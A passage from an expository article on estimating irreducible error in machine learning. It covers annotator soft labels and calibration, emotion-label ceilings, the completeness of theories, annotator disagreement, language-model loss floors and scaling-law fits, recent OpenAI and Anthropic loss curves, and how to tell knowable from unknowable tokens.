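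The researchers first suspected that the network had overfitted to the test images. Some of those images are near-copies of training images, so they tested the network on a version of the test set without the duplicates, and then on a new test set made to resemble the original. The network's error rose slightly on the first and much more on the second, but it was still below the estimated floor.

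A better explanation is that the two sets of labels were made differently. For CIFAR-10, researchers searched the internet for a term such as "frog", shrank the pictures they found to 32 × 32 pixels, and asked people to remove the mistakes. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken pictures and had to choose among ten classes. Many of them were unsure about pictures whose original label was hardly in doubt, because it came from the search that had found the full-size version. The estimated floor was for predicting the annotators' choices, but the network was scored on predicting the original labels. These tasks can have different floors even though the pixels are the same, so a claim about irreducible error has to specify where the labels came from, as well as the loss and the information set.

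To make the Vision Transformer's error comparable with the estimated floor, Ishida and colleagues drew a new test label for each image at random from the CIFAR-10H annotators' answers. The network's error was then equal to the floor or slightly above it, and they concluded that the network had reached the Bayes error for CIFAR-10H or was about to. But the result shows only that the network almost always agreed with most of the annotators. If 80% of annotators call a picture an animal, a classifier that says "animal" has a 20% chance of being wrong on the redrawn label, so any classifier that always sides with the majority has an expected error equal to the estimated floor.

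They also collected about 67 labels for each test image in Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothes, and merged its classes into two. The estimated Bayes error was 3.48%, and an ordinary network with little tuning had an error of 3.85% on redrawn labels. If the shares of annotators choosing each class were accurate, a better model could have removed at most a tenth of the network's errors.

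### Repairing distorted soft labels

More annotators would not fix the CIFAR-10H problem. In one of Ushio and colleagues' simulations, in which every annotator was underconfident, the estimate got worse as the number of labels per case increased. Presumably the downward bias from having few labels had offset some of the distortion, and adding labels removed that bias but not the distortion.

They correct the distorted soft labels by calibration, which also needs one label per image from the process of interest, such as the original CIFAR-10 label. They recommend isotonic calibration, which sorts the images by soft label and then replaces the soft labels with the never-decreasing sequence of probabilities that has the smallest squared error against the real labels.

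Suppose that the shares of annotators who chose "animal" for five images are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and that the original labels are object, animal, object, animal and animal. The second image is labelled animal and the third object, even though the third has the higher share, so the method pools them and gives both a probability of 0.5. The others get probabilities of 0, 1 and 1. The estimated Bayes error falls from 0.30, using the raw shares, to 0.20. Five images are too few for a real estimate, but with thousands the same procedure can show, for instance, that 99% of the pictures with a share of around 0.7 really are animals.

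Ushio and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true Bayes error if the distorted labels put the images in the right order. The annotators can be far too cautious, as long as they are more confident where more confidence is justified. The estimate's error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of images, so eight times as many images are enough to halve the guaranteed upper bound on that error.

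Calibration alone would not be enough, because probabilities of 0.5 for every image can be calibrated even when the Bayes error is zero. The assumption about order rules this out, though an analyst with one original label per image can't fully check that assumption. If the blurry pictures made people equally unsure about an obvious frog and a truly ambiguous image, calibration would give both the same probability. The resulting estimate would be the lowest possible error for someone who sees only the annotators' votes, which is higher than for someone who sees the picture.

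On CIFAR-10, every calibration method that Ushio and colleagues tried gave a far more plausible estimate than the raw shares. On Fashion-MNIST, a method that sorts the images into 25 bins put the floor well above the error of an actual network. Since nobody knows the true Bayes error of a real dataset, they also ran a test that adds a known amount of noise. Replacing a fraction ρ of the labels with coin flips must change the Bayes error from B to ρ/2 + (1 − ρ)B, and a good estimator should show the same change. For example, a floor of 2% should become 11.6% when ρ is 0.2. Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling, an older method that fits an S-shaped curve, both did well on most datasets. Another popular method scored about 37 times worse than isotonic calibration on Fashion-MNIST.

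Both teams also estimated a floor for predicting whether the machine learning conference ICLR would accept a paper, given the reviewers' average score. Ishida and colleagues found floors between 6.8% for 2017 and 9.6% for 2022. The labels are the conference's own decisions, and the data contain no separate measure of whether a paper was good, so they don't support Ushio and colleagues' description of the floor as the chance that the most competent possible reviewer would misjudge a paper. The people who decide can also read the reviews and the paper, so a predictor with the same material might beat a floor that depends only on scores.

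### Emotions and three annotators per text

Few datasets have 50 labels per item. GoEmotions, which contains about 58,000 short texts labeled for 27 emotions and "neutral", averages 3.4 annotators per text. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) asked how much of a classifier's error on these texts is irreducible, and how much the estimate depends on the method used.

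With more than two classes, the lowest achievable error for a text is one minus the probability of its most common label. Inoshita also derives a limit for each text from its entropy, using an inequality that Robert Fano published in 1961. Suppose a classifier guesses one of K labels and is wrong with probability e. Someone who knows the guess could identify the annotator's label by learning two more facts. The first is whether the guess was right, which carries h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits. The second matters only when the guess was wrong, and is which of the other K − 1 labels the annotator chose, at most log₂(K − 1) bits. Together they must cover all the uncertainty in the label, so its entropy H satisfies

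H ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

and any classifier's error must be large enough to make this true.

For example, suppose there are seven possible labels, and annotators would choose joy 60% of the time, surprise 30% and neutral 10%. The entropy is 1.30 bits, and Fano's inequality implies an error of at least 21%. The exact minimum is 40%, because the best guess is joy, which is wrong 40% of the time. Fano's limit is looser because it allows for errors spread evenly over the other six labels. With two labels, log₂(K − 1) is zero and the limit is exact.

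Applying the inequality to each text and then averaging gives a tighter limit than applying it once to the average entropy. If half of all texts are like the one above and the annotators are unanimous about the rest, the limit is 10.6% when calculated text by text and 8.6% when calculated from the average entropy. Inoshita uses the exact minimum for the main results and the Fano limits as a check, because the Fano limits are calculated from a different quantity, entropy, and also connect classification error to log loss.

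Both calculations need the true label probabilities, which are hard to estimate from three annotators. If seven labels were equally likely, the entropy would be 2.8 bits, but an estimate based on the share of the three annotators who chose each label would be too low by 1.5 bits on average. Inoshita therefore compares several estimators, the simplest of which uses these raw shares. A second, called NSB after its inventors, corrects for small samples but tends to overestimate the entropy. A third learns from the whole dataset how annotators typically agree and which labels they confuse, then adjusts each text's shares towards those patterns.

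After merging the emotions into seven groups, Inoshita estimated the error floor at 25.8% from the raw shares, about 38% from the third method and 39.1% from NSB. A widely used public classifier had an error of 38.8%. If the raw-share estimate were right, a third of the classifier's errors would be removable. The NSB estimate would mean that the classifier had already done slightly better than possible.

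Two further steps widen the range. Inoshita divides each text's annotators into two groups, one to estimate the floor and one to grade the classifier, because if the same people did both, their accidental disagreements would affect both numbers. This leaves about two people per text for estimating the floor. Inoshita also fits a model in which each annotator sometimes gives a careless answer unrelated to the text, and removes the estimated carelessness. The table shows the floor as a share of the classifier's error, so 1 would mean no room for improvement.

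| Estimate of the floor | Share of the classifier's error |
|---|---|
| Raw shares, without estimated carelessness | 0.38 |
| Raw shares | about 0.52 |
| NSB and the pattern-based method | 0.90 to 1.03 |

The same classifier on the same texts can therefore seem to have a lot of room for improvement or none. Inoshita treats values above 1 as a sign of a faulty estimate, not of superhuman performance, and accepts only a claim that holds at the bottom of the range under every setting. Across different random splits and strengths of the carelessness correction, the lowest value was 0.3375, so at least about 33% of the classifier's error on GoEmotions is irreducible.

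This figure is probably far too low. In a simulation with as many annotators as the real data, the carelessness correction put the average rate of careless answers at 37.5% when it was 21.2%. In one case, it gave a floor of 21.6% when the true value was 37.3%. Another simulation, with three annotators per text and a true floor of 26.1%, tested the methods without that correction. The raw shares were too low by 7.2 points on average and NSB too high by 6.4, while the pattern-based method was off by 0.1. That supports the view that the classifier is close to its floor, but the simulated data followed the family of patterns that this method assumes, and real texts may not.

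Comparing models doesn't show whether the error can be reduced either. Three other classifiers trained on emotion labels had errors between 38.2% and 41.9%, and the largest did no better than the smaller ones. They may all be near the irreducible error, or they may share a weakness, as models did in the cellular automaton experiments. GPT-4o-mini, the only general-purpose language model in the comparison, had a much higher error of 52.6%, but it was a small model even in 2024.

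Inoshita also estimated a floor for each emotion, for the task of detecting only whether that emotion is present. The floors ranged from 0.33% for grief to 21.8% for neutral. Inoshita interprets the low values as a sign that annotators agree about rare emotions, but rarity alone could explain them. Annotators chose grief about 0.3% of the time, so a program that never reports grief would have an error rate close to the floor.

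### How much of the possible improvement a model achieves

Dividing the floor by a model's error can be misleading when a task is mostly noise. Suppose the best possible classifier is wrong 40% of the time, and one that gives the same answer to every text is wrong 45% of the time. The second classifier has learned nothing, but its ratio is 0.40/0.45, or 0.89.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, avoid this by starting from a naive prediction. They define a model's completeness as the share of the achievable improvement that it delivers:

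completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − irreducible error)

The classifier that gives one answer to everything would score zero, and a Bayes-optimal one would score 100%.

In one example, Fudenberg and colleagues examined how people value gambles. They used data from an earlier experiment in which 179 students in Zurich considered the same 50 lotteries, each with two possible outcomes. For each lottery, the students stated the smallest certain payment they would prefer to it. This produced 8,906 answers, or about 178 per lottery, which was enough for the researchers to estimate the irreducible error with a lookup table. The table predicts the average answer other students gave to the same lottery. The researchers tested all predictions on answers they had not used for fitting.

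The naive prediction, the lottery's average payout, had a mean squared error of 103.81. Expected utility theory, the standard economic model, reduced this to 99.67. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, reduced it to 67.38. The lookup table's error was only slightly lower, at 65.58. Prospect theory's completeness is therefore (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58), or 95%, compared with 11% for expected utility. The last few percentage points are uncertain, because the gap between prospect theory and the table is smaller than the standard error of either.

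A researcher who wants better predictions for these lotteries should therefore look for new information instead of a better formula. Much of the remaining error comes from different students giving different answers to the same lottery, and a model given only the prizes and probabilities must predict the same answer for everyone. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest grouping people by their answers to other lotteries. They also warn that completeness depends on which cases the experimenter chose, and prospect theory might do worse on lotteries with more than two outcomes.

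### What disagreement between annotators means

Annotators may disagree about a text because it is ambiguous and the same person could reasonably read it either way, because some annotators were careless, or because different groups of people consistently read it differently. All three causes produce the same soft label, and the estimators above count all the disagreement as irreducible without a further assumption.

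In a made-up example, a comment is about an ethnic group whose members are 20% of the annotators. Of the group's members, 90% find the comment offensive, compared with 5% of everyone else. Overall, 22% of annotators call it offensive, so the majority label is "not offensive" and the irreducible error for a classifier that sees only the text is 22%. If the classifier also knew whether each annotator belonged to the group, its lowest achievable error would be 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 6%. Recruiting more annotators from the same pool would only make the 22% estimate more precise.

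Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, tested whether such differences are predictable in real data. They used a dataset in which five people rated how offensive each text was, from 0 to 4, and also answered questions about themselves. A model that saw only the text predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.88 points. Adding either the person's demographic details or their survey answers, such as whether they had been a target of toxic content online, reduced the error to 0.79. Adding both reduced it to 0.69. The model also became better at predicting how much the five raters would disagree, with its error in the variance of their ratings falling from 1.16 to 0.78.

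A model could predict some of the disagreement from who was rating, so at least that part was not noise. The experiment doesn't show exactly how much this information lowered the irreducible error, because the text-only model was trained on average ratings and may not have been the best possible predictor of individual ones.

Fleisig and colleagues review earlier research that found several reasons for such differences. Ratings of racism vary with the annotator's race and politics, and less experienced annotators are more likely to label a text as hate speech. Annotators were less likely to find a text in African-American English offensive if they knew about the dialect. Majority labels match White annotators' labels more closely than those of Black annotators, who are underrepresented in typical annotator pools.

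Inoshita estimated that 26% of labels in an irony dataset and 15% in an offensiveness dataset were careless. Removing these labels lowered the error floor from 20.6% to 13.9% for irony and from 17.3% to 13.7% for offensiveness. But the method assumes that all annotators share one set of probabilities for each text and differ only in how often they answer carelessly. It could therefore classify an annotator as careless for consistently reading texts differently from the others, even if the annotator has a good reason. Correcting for carelessness might then remove the same minority readings that a majority vote does.

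Fleisig and colleagues argue that when a text may harm a particular group, its members are usually well placed to judge it, because they are the most affected and have the most relevant experience. Their full system predicts which group a text targets and how annotators from that group would rate it, so that a moderator can see where the group would probably disagree with the majority. Using the targeted group's ratings as the outcome to predict also changes the irreducible error. In the made-up example, a filter that lets the comment through is wrong for 22% of all annotators but for 90% of those in the targeted group. An audit that excludes irreducible errors would not count this decision against the filter if it used all annotators' labels, but would count it as an avoidable mistake if it used the targeted group's labels.

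## The loss floor of language models

Researchers can show one photograph to 50 people, but almost every long passage of text has only one recorded continuation. Predicting attendance from the clinic's most detailed records has the same problem, because no case repeats and so nobody can count outcomes. People have mostly estimated the irreducible error of text by measuring the loss of larger and larger models, fitting a curve, and calculating where it would level off.

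### Next-token loss

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example "I really like chocolate", where the model receives the first three words and predicts the fourth. If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.2, its log loss is 1.61 nats. The average log loss over all tokens in a test text is the model's cross-entropy, or log-perplexity.

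The loss also measures how well a model can compress text. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that anyone who has the model can store a token to which it assigns probability p in about −log₂ p bits and recover it exactly. At a loss of 0.99 nats per token, 1,000 tokens take up about 1,430 bits, compared with about 1,100 at a loss of 0.76. The entropy of the text is the smallest average size any lossless method could reach.

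### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy of English long before language models could predict it well. For *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he asked a person to guess the next character of a passage, and to keep guessing until they got it right. The possible characters were the 26 letters and a space. Given about 100 preceding characters, the person's first guess was right 80% of the time.

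Shannon then replaced each character with the number of guesses it took, which turned the passage into a string of mostly 1s. An identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses, could recover the passage from this string by guessing each character until reaching the recorded number. The string therefore contains all the information in the passage, so the entropy of the passage can't be higher than that of the string.

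Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time, the second 10% and the third 10%. The entropy of these frequencies is 0.92 bits, which is the upper limit on the true entropy per character. The true entropy equals this limit if every character has the same 80:10:10 distribution. But the same frequencies could come from a passage in which 70% of characters are certain and the other 30% are three-way ties. The true entropy would then be 0.3 × log₂ 3, or 0.48 bits, which is the lower limit if the guesser always tries the characters in order of their true probability.

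Shannon's data gave a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character with about 100 characters of context, and 1.2 to 2.1 with about 15. In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next character instead, which measures their log loss directly, and got about 1.3 bits.

The lower figure is less certain than the upper one because it assumes an ideal guesser. A person guessing the digits of π would be equally likely to need any number of guesses from one to ten, so Shannon's formula would give a lower limit of 3.3 bits per digit, even though a short program can produce every digit. If English contains patterns that people don't notice, its entropy could likewise be below 0.6 bits.

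### Extrapolating to an unlimited model

Language models made it possible to study how the loss changes as the predictor improves. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that multiplying a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by ten cut its loss by about 16%, as long as training data and computing power were not limited. Their formula had no floor, but they pointed out that it would eventually have to fail because text has some entropy.

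Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the cost of having a limited model, and the third the cost of having limited data. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, which leaves E. Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted E as the entropy of natural text. Their published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

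Chinchilla, a larger model based on these findings, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term is 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34 = 0.083 nats, and its data term is 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 0.163 nats. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a predicted loss of about 1.94 nats. Doubling the parameters would reduce the loss by 0.018 nats, and doubling the data would reduce it by 0.029. Halving the size term takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about twelve times as much data.

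Two years later, *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered most of the data points from a chart in the original paper and fitted the same formula again, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. It also found that uncertainty ranges as narrow as the original ones would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when the original team had probably done fewer than 500. The original team traced the problem to a fitting program that had stopped too early.

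| Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss, 2022 fit | Predicted loss, 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.891 | 1.929 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 1.859 | 1.931 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 1.886 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.690 | 1.817 |

Both fits use the same formula and essentially the same experiments. They give nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, but the reducible part is 0.25 nats under the first fit and 0.16 under the second. For a model ten times larger with ten times the data, the first fit predicts a loss of 1.814, slightly below the second fit's floor.

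### What the fitted floor depends on

Nobody has observed a loss close to E. Under the 2022 fit, getting within 0.01 nats of the floor, with the excess split equally between the two terms, would take about 280 trillion parameters and 360 quadrillion training tokens. That is about 4,000 times Chinchilla's size and 250,000 times its data. The estimate of E therefore depends on the formula holding far beyond the range anyone has tested.

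The formula assumes that all the loss that larger models or more data could eventually remove shrinks as a power of N or D. If part of it shrinks much more slowly, or starts to shrink only in much larger models, the fit will include that part in E. This error can be large. In the cellular automaton experiments, the loss under rule 30 stayed flat, so a curve fitted to it would have put the floor near the starting loss when the true floor was zero.

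Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of their E at about 0.03, so the original 1.69 is roughly four standard errors from their estimate. This standard error measures how much E would vary if someone repeated the experiments and the formula were exactly right. It doesn't cover the risk that a different formula would give a different E.

E also depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. By a common rule of thumb, an English token averages four characters, which would make 1.69 nats per token about 0.42 nats per character. With a tokenizer that averaged five characters per token, the floor for the same text would be 2.11 nats per token. At four characters per token, the 2022 floor is about 0.6 bits per character, which matches Shannon's lower limit. The match is weak confirmation, because Shannon used one book without punctuation or capital letters, and Hoffmann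 and colleagues used a large mixture of web pages, books, news and code.

Different kinds of text also have different floors. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark that measures loss separately on 546 domains of English and code, so researchers don't have to assume that results on one kind of text hold for others. The floor also depends on how much earlier text the model receives. In Shannon's experiment, the upper limit on the floor fell from 2.1 to 1.3 bits when the context grew from about 15 characters to 100. A longer context enlarges a language model's information set in the same way.

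### OpenAI's record on its own code

In November 2026, OpenAI published data that offer a rare chance to compare this kind of extrapolation with later results. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. OpenAI measured the base models, before the reinforcement learning that trains them to reason and act as assistants. The values below come from two Chinese news reports, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026).

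| OpenAI model | Loss on held-out code |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| o3 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 |

All these losses are far below the 1.69 of the 2022 fit, but they don't refute it, because code is more predictable than most prose and the tokenizers differ. Comparing OpenAI's models over time is more useful. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The size of the speedup depends on the method, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*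 (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times.

Under the scaling law, a company's loss curve should normally flatten gradually, even if its computing power grows at a steady exponential rate. In the 2022 fit, increasing both Chinchilla's parameters and its data tenfold lowers the loss by 0.123 nats, and doing so again lowers it by only 0.061. Each step takes about 100 times as much computation.

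Anthropic followed on December 4 with its own loss curve, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to 机器之心, the loss was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025. It then fell to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. The two companies used different data, so Anthropic's lower numbers don't mean that its models predict better.

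Anthropic's acceleration is also weaker. Its loss fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, then about twice as fast, by 0.043 a year, up to the unreleased model. Techkoll reports that METR also sees a faster fall in 2026 for Anthropic, but a less distinct one than for OpenAI, perhaps because Anthropic's loss had kept declining while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

### Why the loss fell faster

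One explanation, which gw (2026) argues for in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its research and computing power kept growing. On this account, OpenAI then applied two years of research at once in a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, and followed it with a few larger training runs. In the formula, N and D would have stayed almost constant and then grown quickly. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to beat it. The timing fits, since Spud appeared close to the bend in METR's lines.

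Better algorithms and data could have the same effect, because a model trained more efficiently has the loss that the old formula would predict for a larger one. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's progress supports this explanation. According to 机器之心, he says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities, and his colleague Sam McCandlish says that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, less than outsiders tend to assume. But this evidence is about a different company, and the two explanations overlap, because two years of accumulated research presumably includes better algorithms. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training computation instead of date. That would help separate the two explanations, because late scaling would move models along an existing curve, while better algorithms would move the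 curve itself.

Other explanations concern the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, warns that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a new tokenizer can hide progress. For example, if GPT-4o's tokens were 5% longer on average, its loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.861 per token of the old length, a noticeable improvement on GPT-4. That could explain part of the flat stretch, but not the steep fall in 2026, unless the tokenizer had changed again to one with shorter tokens.

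Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, and that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an artifact. A small set makes the level of the loss uncertain, but it affects comparisons between models less, because they all predict the same code, so an unusually hard file raises every model's loss. An unrepresentative set would be a bigger problem, for instance if newer models happen to predict its style of code unusually well.

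Ord also objects that recent models train on more code, so their loss on code may have fallen faster than their loss on text in general. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested 19 models with downloadable weights on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, using a loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. All the texts were newer than the models' training data. The losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, which suggests that the choice of code matters little. But OpenAI's models may differ, and losses can correlate strongly without falling at the same rate.

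Two broad capability indexes did not start rising faster to match the fall in loss, according to Techkoll's account of a METR research note of December 5. One might expect them to if the fall reflects better models. METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, so capabilities could keep rising while the base model's loss barely moved. This is a hypothesis, and METR says such notes are less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

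OpenAI's earlier models fit that hypothesis. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of one index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137. The floor on next-token loss therefore does not limit what a model can do after further training. Conversely, in an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite log-perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Partly for such reasons, Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about how far AI developers should rely on loss in any agreement to limit the pace of progress.

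### A plateau that was not a floor

In the two years to spring 2025, loss fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.902 for o3. A curve with a floor of about 0.90 fits these numbers well. By November 2026, OpenAI had a model with a loss of 0.732, so that estimate of the floor would have been at least 0.17 nats too high, which is more than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to o3.

The supposed floor was already doubtful at the time, because GPT-4.5, which was larger than the other models, had a loss of 0.876, which was below it. Mowshowitz notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. Raschka, who had argued that pretraining was not reaching a plateau, also thinks that reinforcement learning and the software around the models were getting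 most of the attention. The loss may therefore have stayed flat more because of what OpenAI was working on than because of how predictable its code was.

A forecaster with only the loss figures could not have known this. In late 2025, those figures were consistent with a floor just below the best model's loss and with one far lower, just as the outcomes of patients with unique records were consistent with both the coin world and the fixed world.

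The new figures don't show where the floor is either. 杨 reports Pachocki as saying that nobody knows the entropy of the text, and that close to the floor even a small fall in loss could bring a large gain in intelligence. Kaplan's three objections to loss as a basis for limits concern reinforcement learning, manipulation and incentives rather than the unknown entropy, but the entropy affects how to interpret both companies' curves. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.029 nats from GPT-6.2 Astra to the unreleased model. That is nearly half of the excess loss if the entropy of the code is 0.70 nats per token, but only 8% if it is 0.40.

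Pachocki expects models to reach losses between 0.68 and 0.70 and to gain abilities there that nobody can yet test for. If he is right, the entropy must be lower still. The firmest conclusion for now is that the entropy of this code is at most about 0.732 nats per token, because a model's expected loss can't be below the entropy. This assumes that the small sample is representative and that none of it was in the training data. A better model can reduce this upper limit, but a model that fails to do so doesn't establish a minimum for the entropy.

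## Single tokens: what a language model could still learn

The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic are averages over a whole body of text. Even someone who knew the text's exact entropy could not say which tokens a better model would predict. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, illustrate the problem with two prompts about a Swedish lake. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", the next word will usually be "Sweden", although a writer might continue with "the European Union". After "Vänern is", it could be "a", "the", "located" or many other words.

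Suppose a small model gives four continuations a probability of 1/4 each after both prompts. Its entropy is 2 bits in both cases, and if one of the four comes next, its log loss is also 2 bits (1.39 nats). If the four words really are equally likely after "Vänern is", no model can do better there, but after the longer prompt, almost all of the loss is excess. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) warns that a token's entropy can't by itself separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

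### A larger model in place of the truth

Nobody knows the true probabilities for free text, so Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues used a larger model's predictions as a substitute. They ran the same passages through a small and a large model from one family, such as the versions of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. If the small model was uncertain about a token and the large one was almost certain, they classed the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. These tokens were often dates, names or technical terms. If both models were uncertain, they classed the small model's uncertainty as "aleatoric-like".

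The researchers then tested whether someone with only the small model could tell the two kinds of token apart. They trained a linear probe, which predicts the kind of token from a weighted sum of the small model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes the text). They took the passages from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, because a large model that had memorised an article would be confident about every word.

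A probe could do well on this task by using only the small model's entropy, because the two models' entropies tend to rise and fall together. To remove this shortcut, the researchers trained separate probes for narrow bands of the small model's entropy, such as 2 to 3 bits. Within each band, they kept only tokens where the large model's entropy was either close to zero or in the same band. They used equal numbers of each kind and also matched the preceding tokens, since any model is uncertain after a full stop.

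The table gives each probe's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random token of one class above a random token of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. All the probes were trained only on Wikipedia.

| Test text | LLaMA, 7 and 30 billion | LLaMA, 7 and 65 billion | Pythia, 1.4 and 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
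| Code | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

On Wikipedia, the best possible cut-off on the small model's entropy had an AUC of only 0.54 for both LLaMA pairs and 0.59 for Pythia. The small models' activations therefore contain information, missing from their entropy, about what a larger model could predict. Much of this information carries over to other kinds of text, so the probes can't have relied only on phrases typical of Wikipedia.

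These scores overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers had left out every token where the large model's entropy was in between. A user with only the small model couldn't identify those tokens. When the researchers used a single boundary at 1 bit instead, accuracy for the 7- and 65-billion-parameter pair fell from about 85% to 75%. On ordinary text, where the two classes aren't equally common, the method was usually right about the tokens it flagged as correctable but missed many others.

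### Putting candidate answers in the context

Training a probe requires a large model, so Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues also devised a test that runs on the small model alone. The test builds a new prompt for each of the model's most likely next tokens. Each new prompt contains the original prompt, the token, a marker that starts a new document, and the original prompt again. The score is the lowest entropy among the model's predictions for these new prompts, and a low score suggests epistemic uncertainty.

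A document stating that Vänern is the largest lake in Sweden is good evidence of how a second document will complete the same sentence, but a document that begins "Vänern is a" is much weaker evidence of how another writer would begin.

A small transformer trained on artificial questions behaved this way. The first bit of each question showed whether its answer was fixed or randomly drawn each time. When the context included an answer, the model adopted it if the question had a fixed answer, even if the one in the context was wrong, and ignored it otherwise.

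The test's results were less consistent on real models. For LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, its AUC was between 0.68 and 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the model's entropy. With 30 billion parameters, it was only 0.61. Leaving out the marker between the documents removed most of the benefit. On three Pythia models, the test's AUC was 0.53 or 0.54, no better than entropy. The method therefore can't yet serve as a general test of what is knowable, but it shows that some models respond differently to the two kinds of uncertainty.

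### Gaps in the larger model

The larger model supplied the labels in all these experiments on real text, and there are facts it hasn't learned. If neither model has learned an obscure footballer's birth date, both will be uncertain, and the date will count as aleatoric-like even though it could be looked up in a reference book. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues describe this class as a catch-all for both tokens with many valid continuations and facts that the large model hasn't learned either.

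The labels can also err in the other direction. If the large model has memorised a passage, the passage's wording will look like a fact that the small model failed to learn. Since the labels depend on the large model's entropy and not on whether its prediction was right, a confident mistake would also count as knowledge.

The researchers expect a larger substitute to know more facts but also to have memorised more text. Replacing the 30-billion-parameter model with the 65-billion-parameter one made little difference. They also tried to avoid using a large model by writing questions from a database of facts. For example, a question about who wrote a certain book has one answer, while a request for a book by a certain author often has several. They could not produce enough varied questions, or get the models to answer them as expected, before publication.

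If a larger model predicts a group of tokens better than a smaller one, some of the smaller model's loss on them was reducible. As with the loss curves, though, the loss could still be reducible even if the larger model does no better.

### Two answers to the same question

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, use a second answer to each question instead of a larger model. Suppose a coin comes up heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and the two are equally likely. A model that can't tell which coin it has will correctly predict heads with probability 0.5, as it would for a fair coin. But the probability of two heads in a row is

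½ × 0.2² + ½ × 0.8² = 0.34

whereas for a fair coin it is 0.25. The difference of 0.09 is the variance of the unknown bias, which is always 0.3 away from its average, and 0.3² is 0.09. It is also the model's excess loss under squared error. Predicting 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25, and someone who knew the bias would have 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

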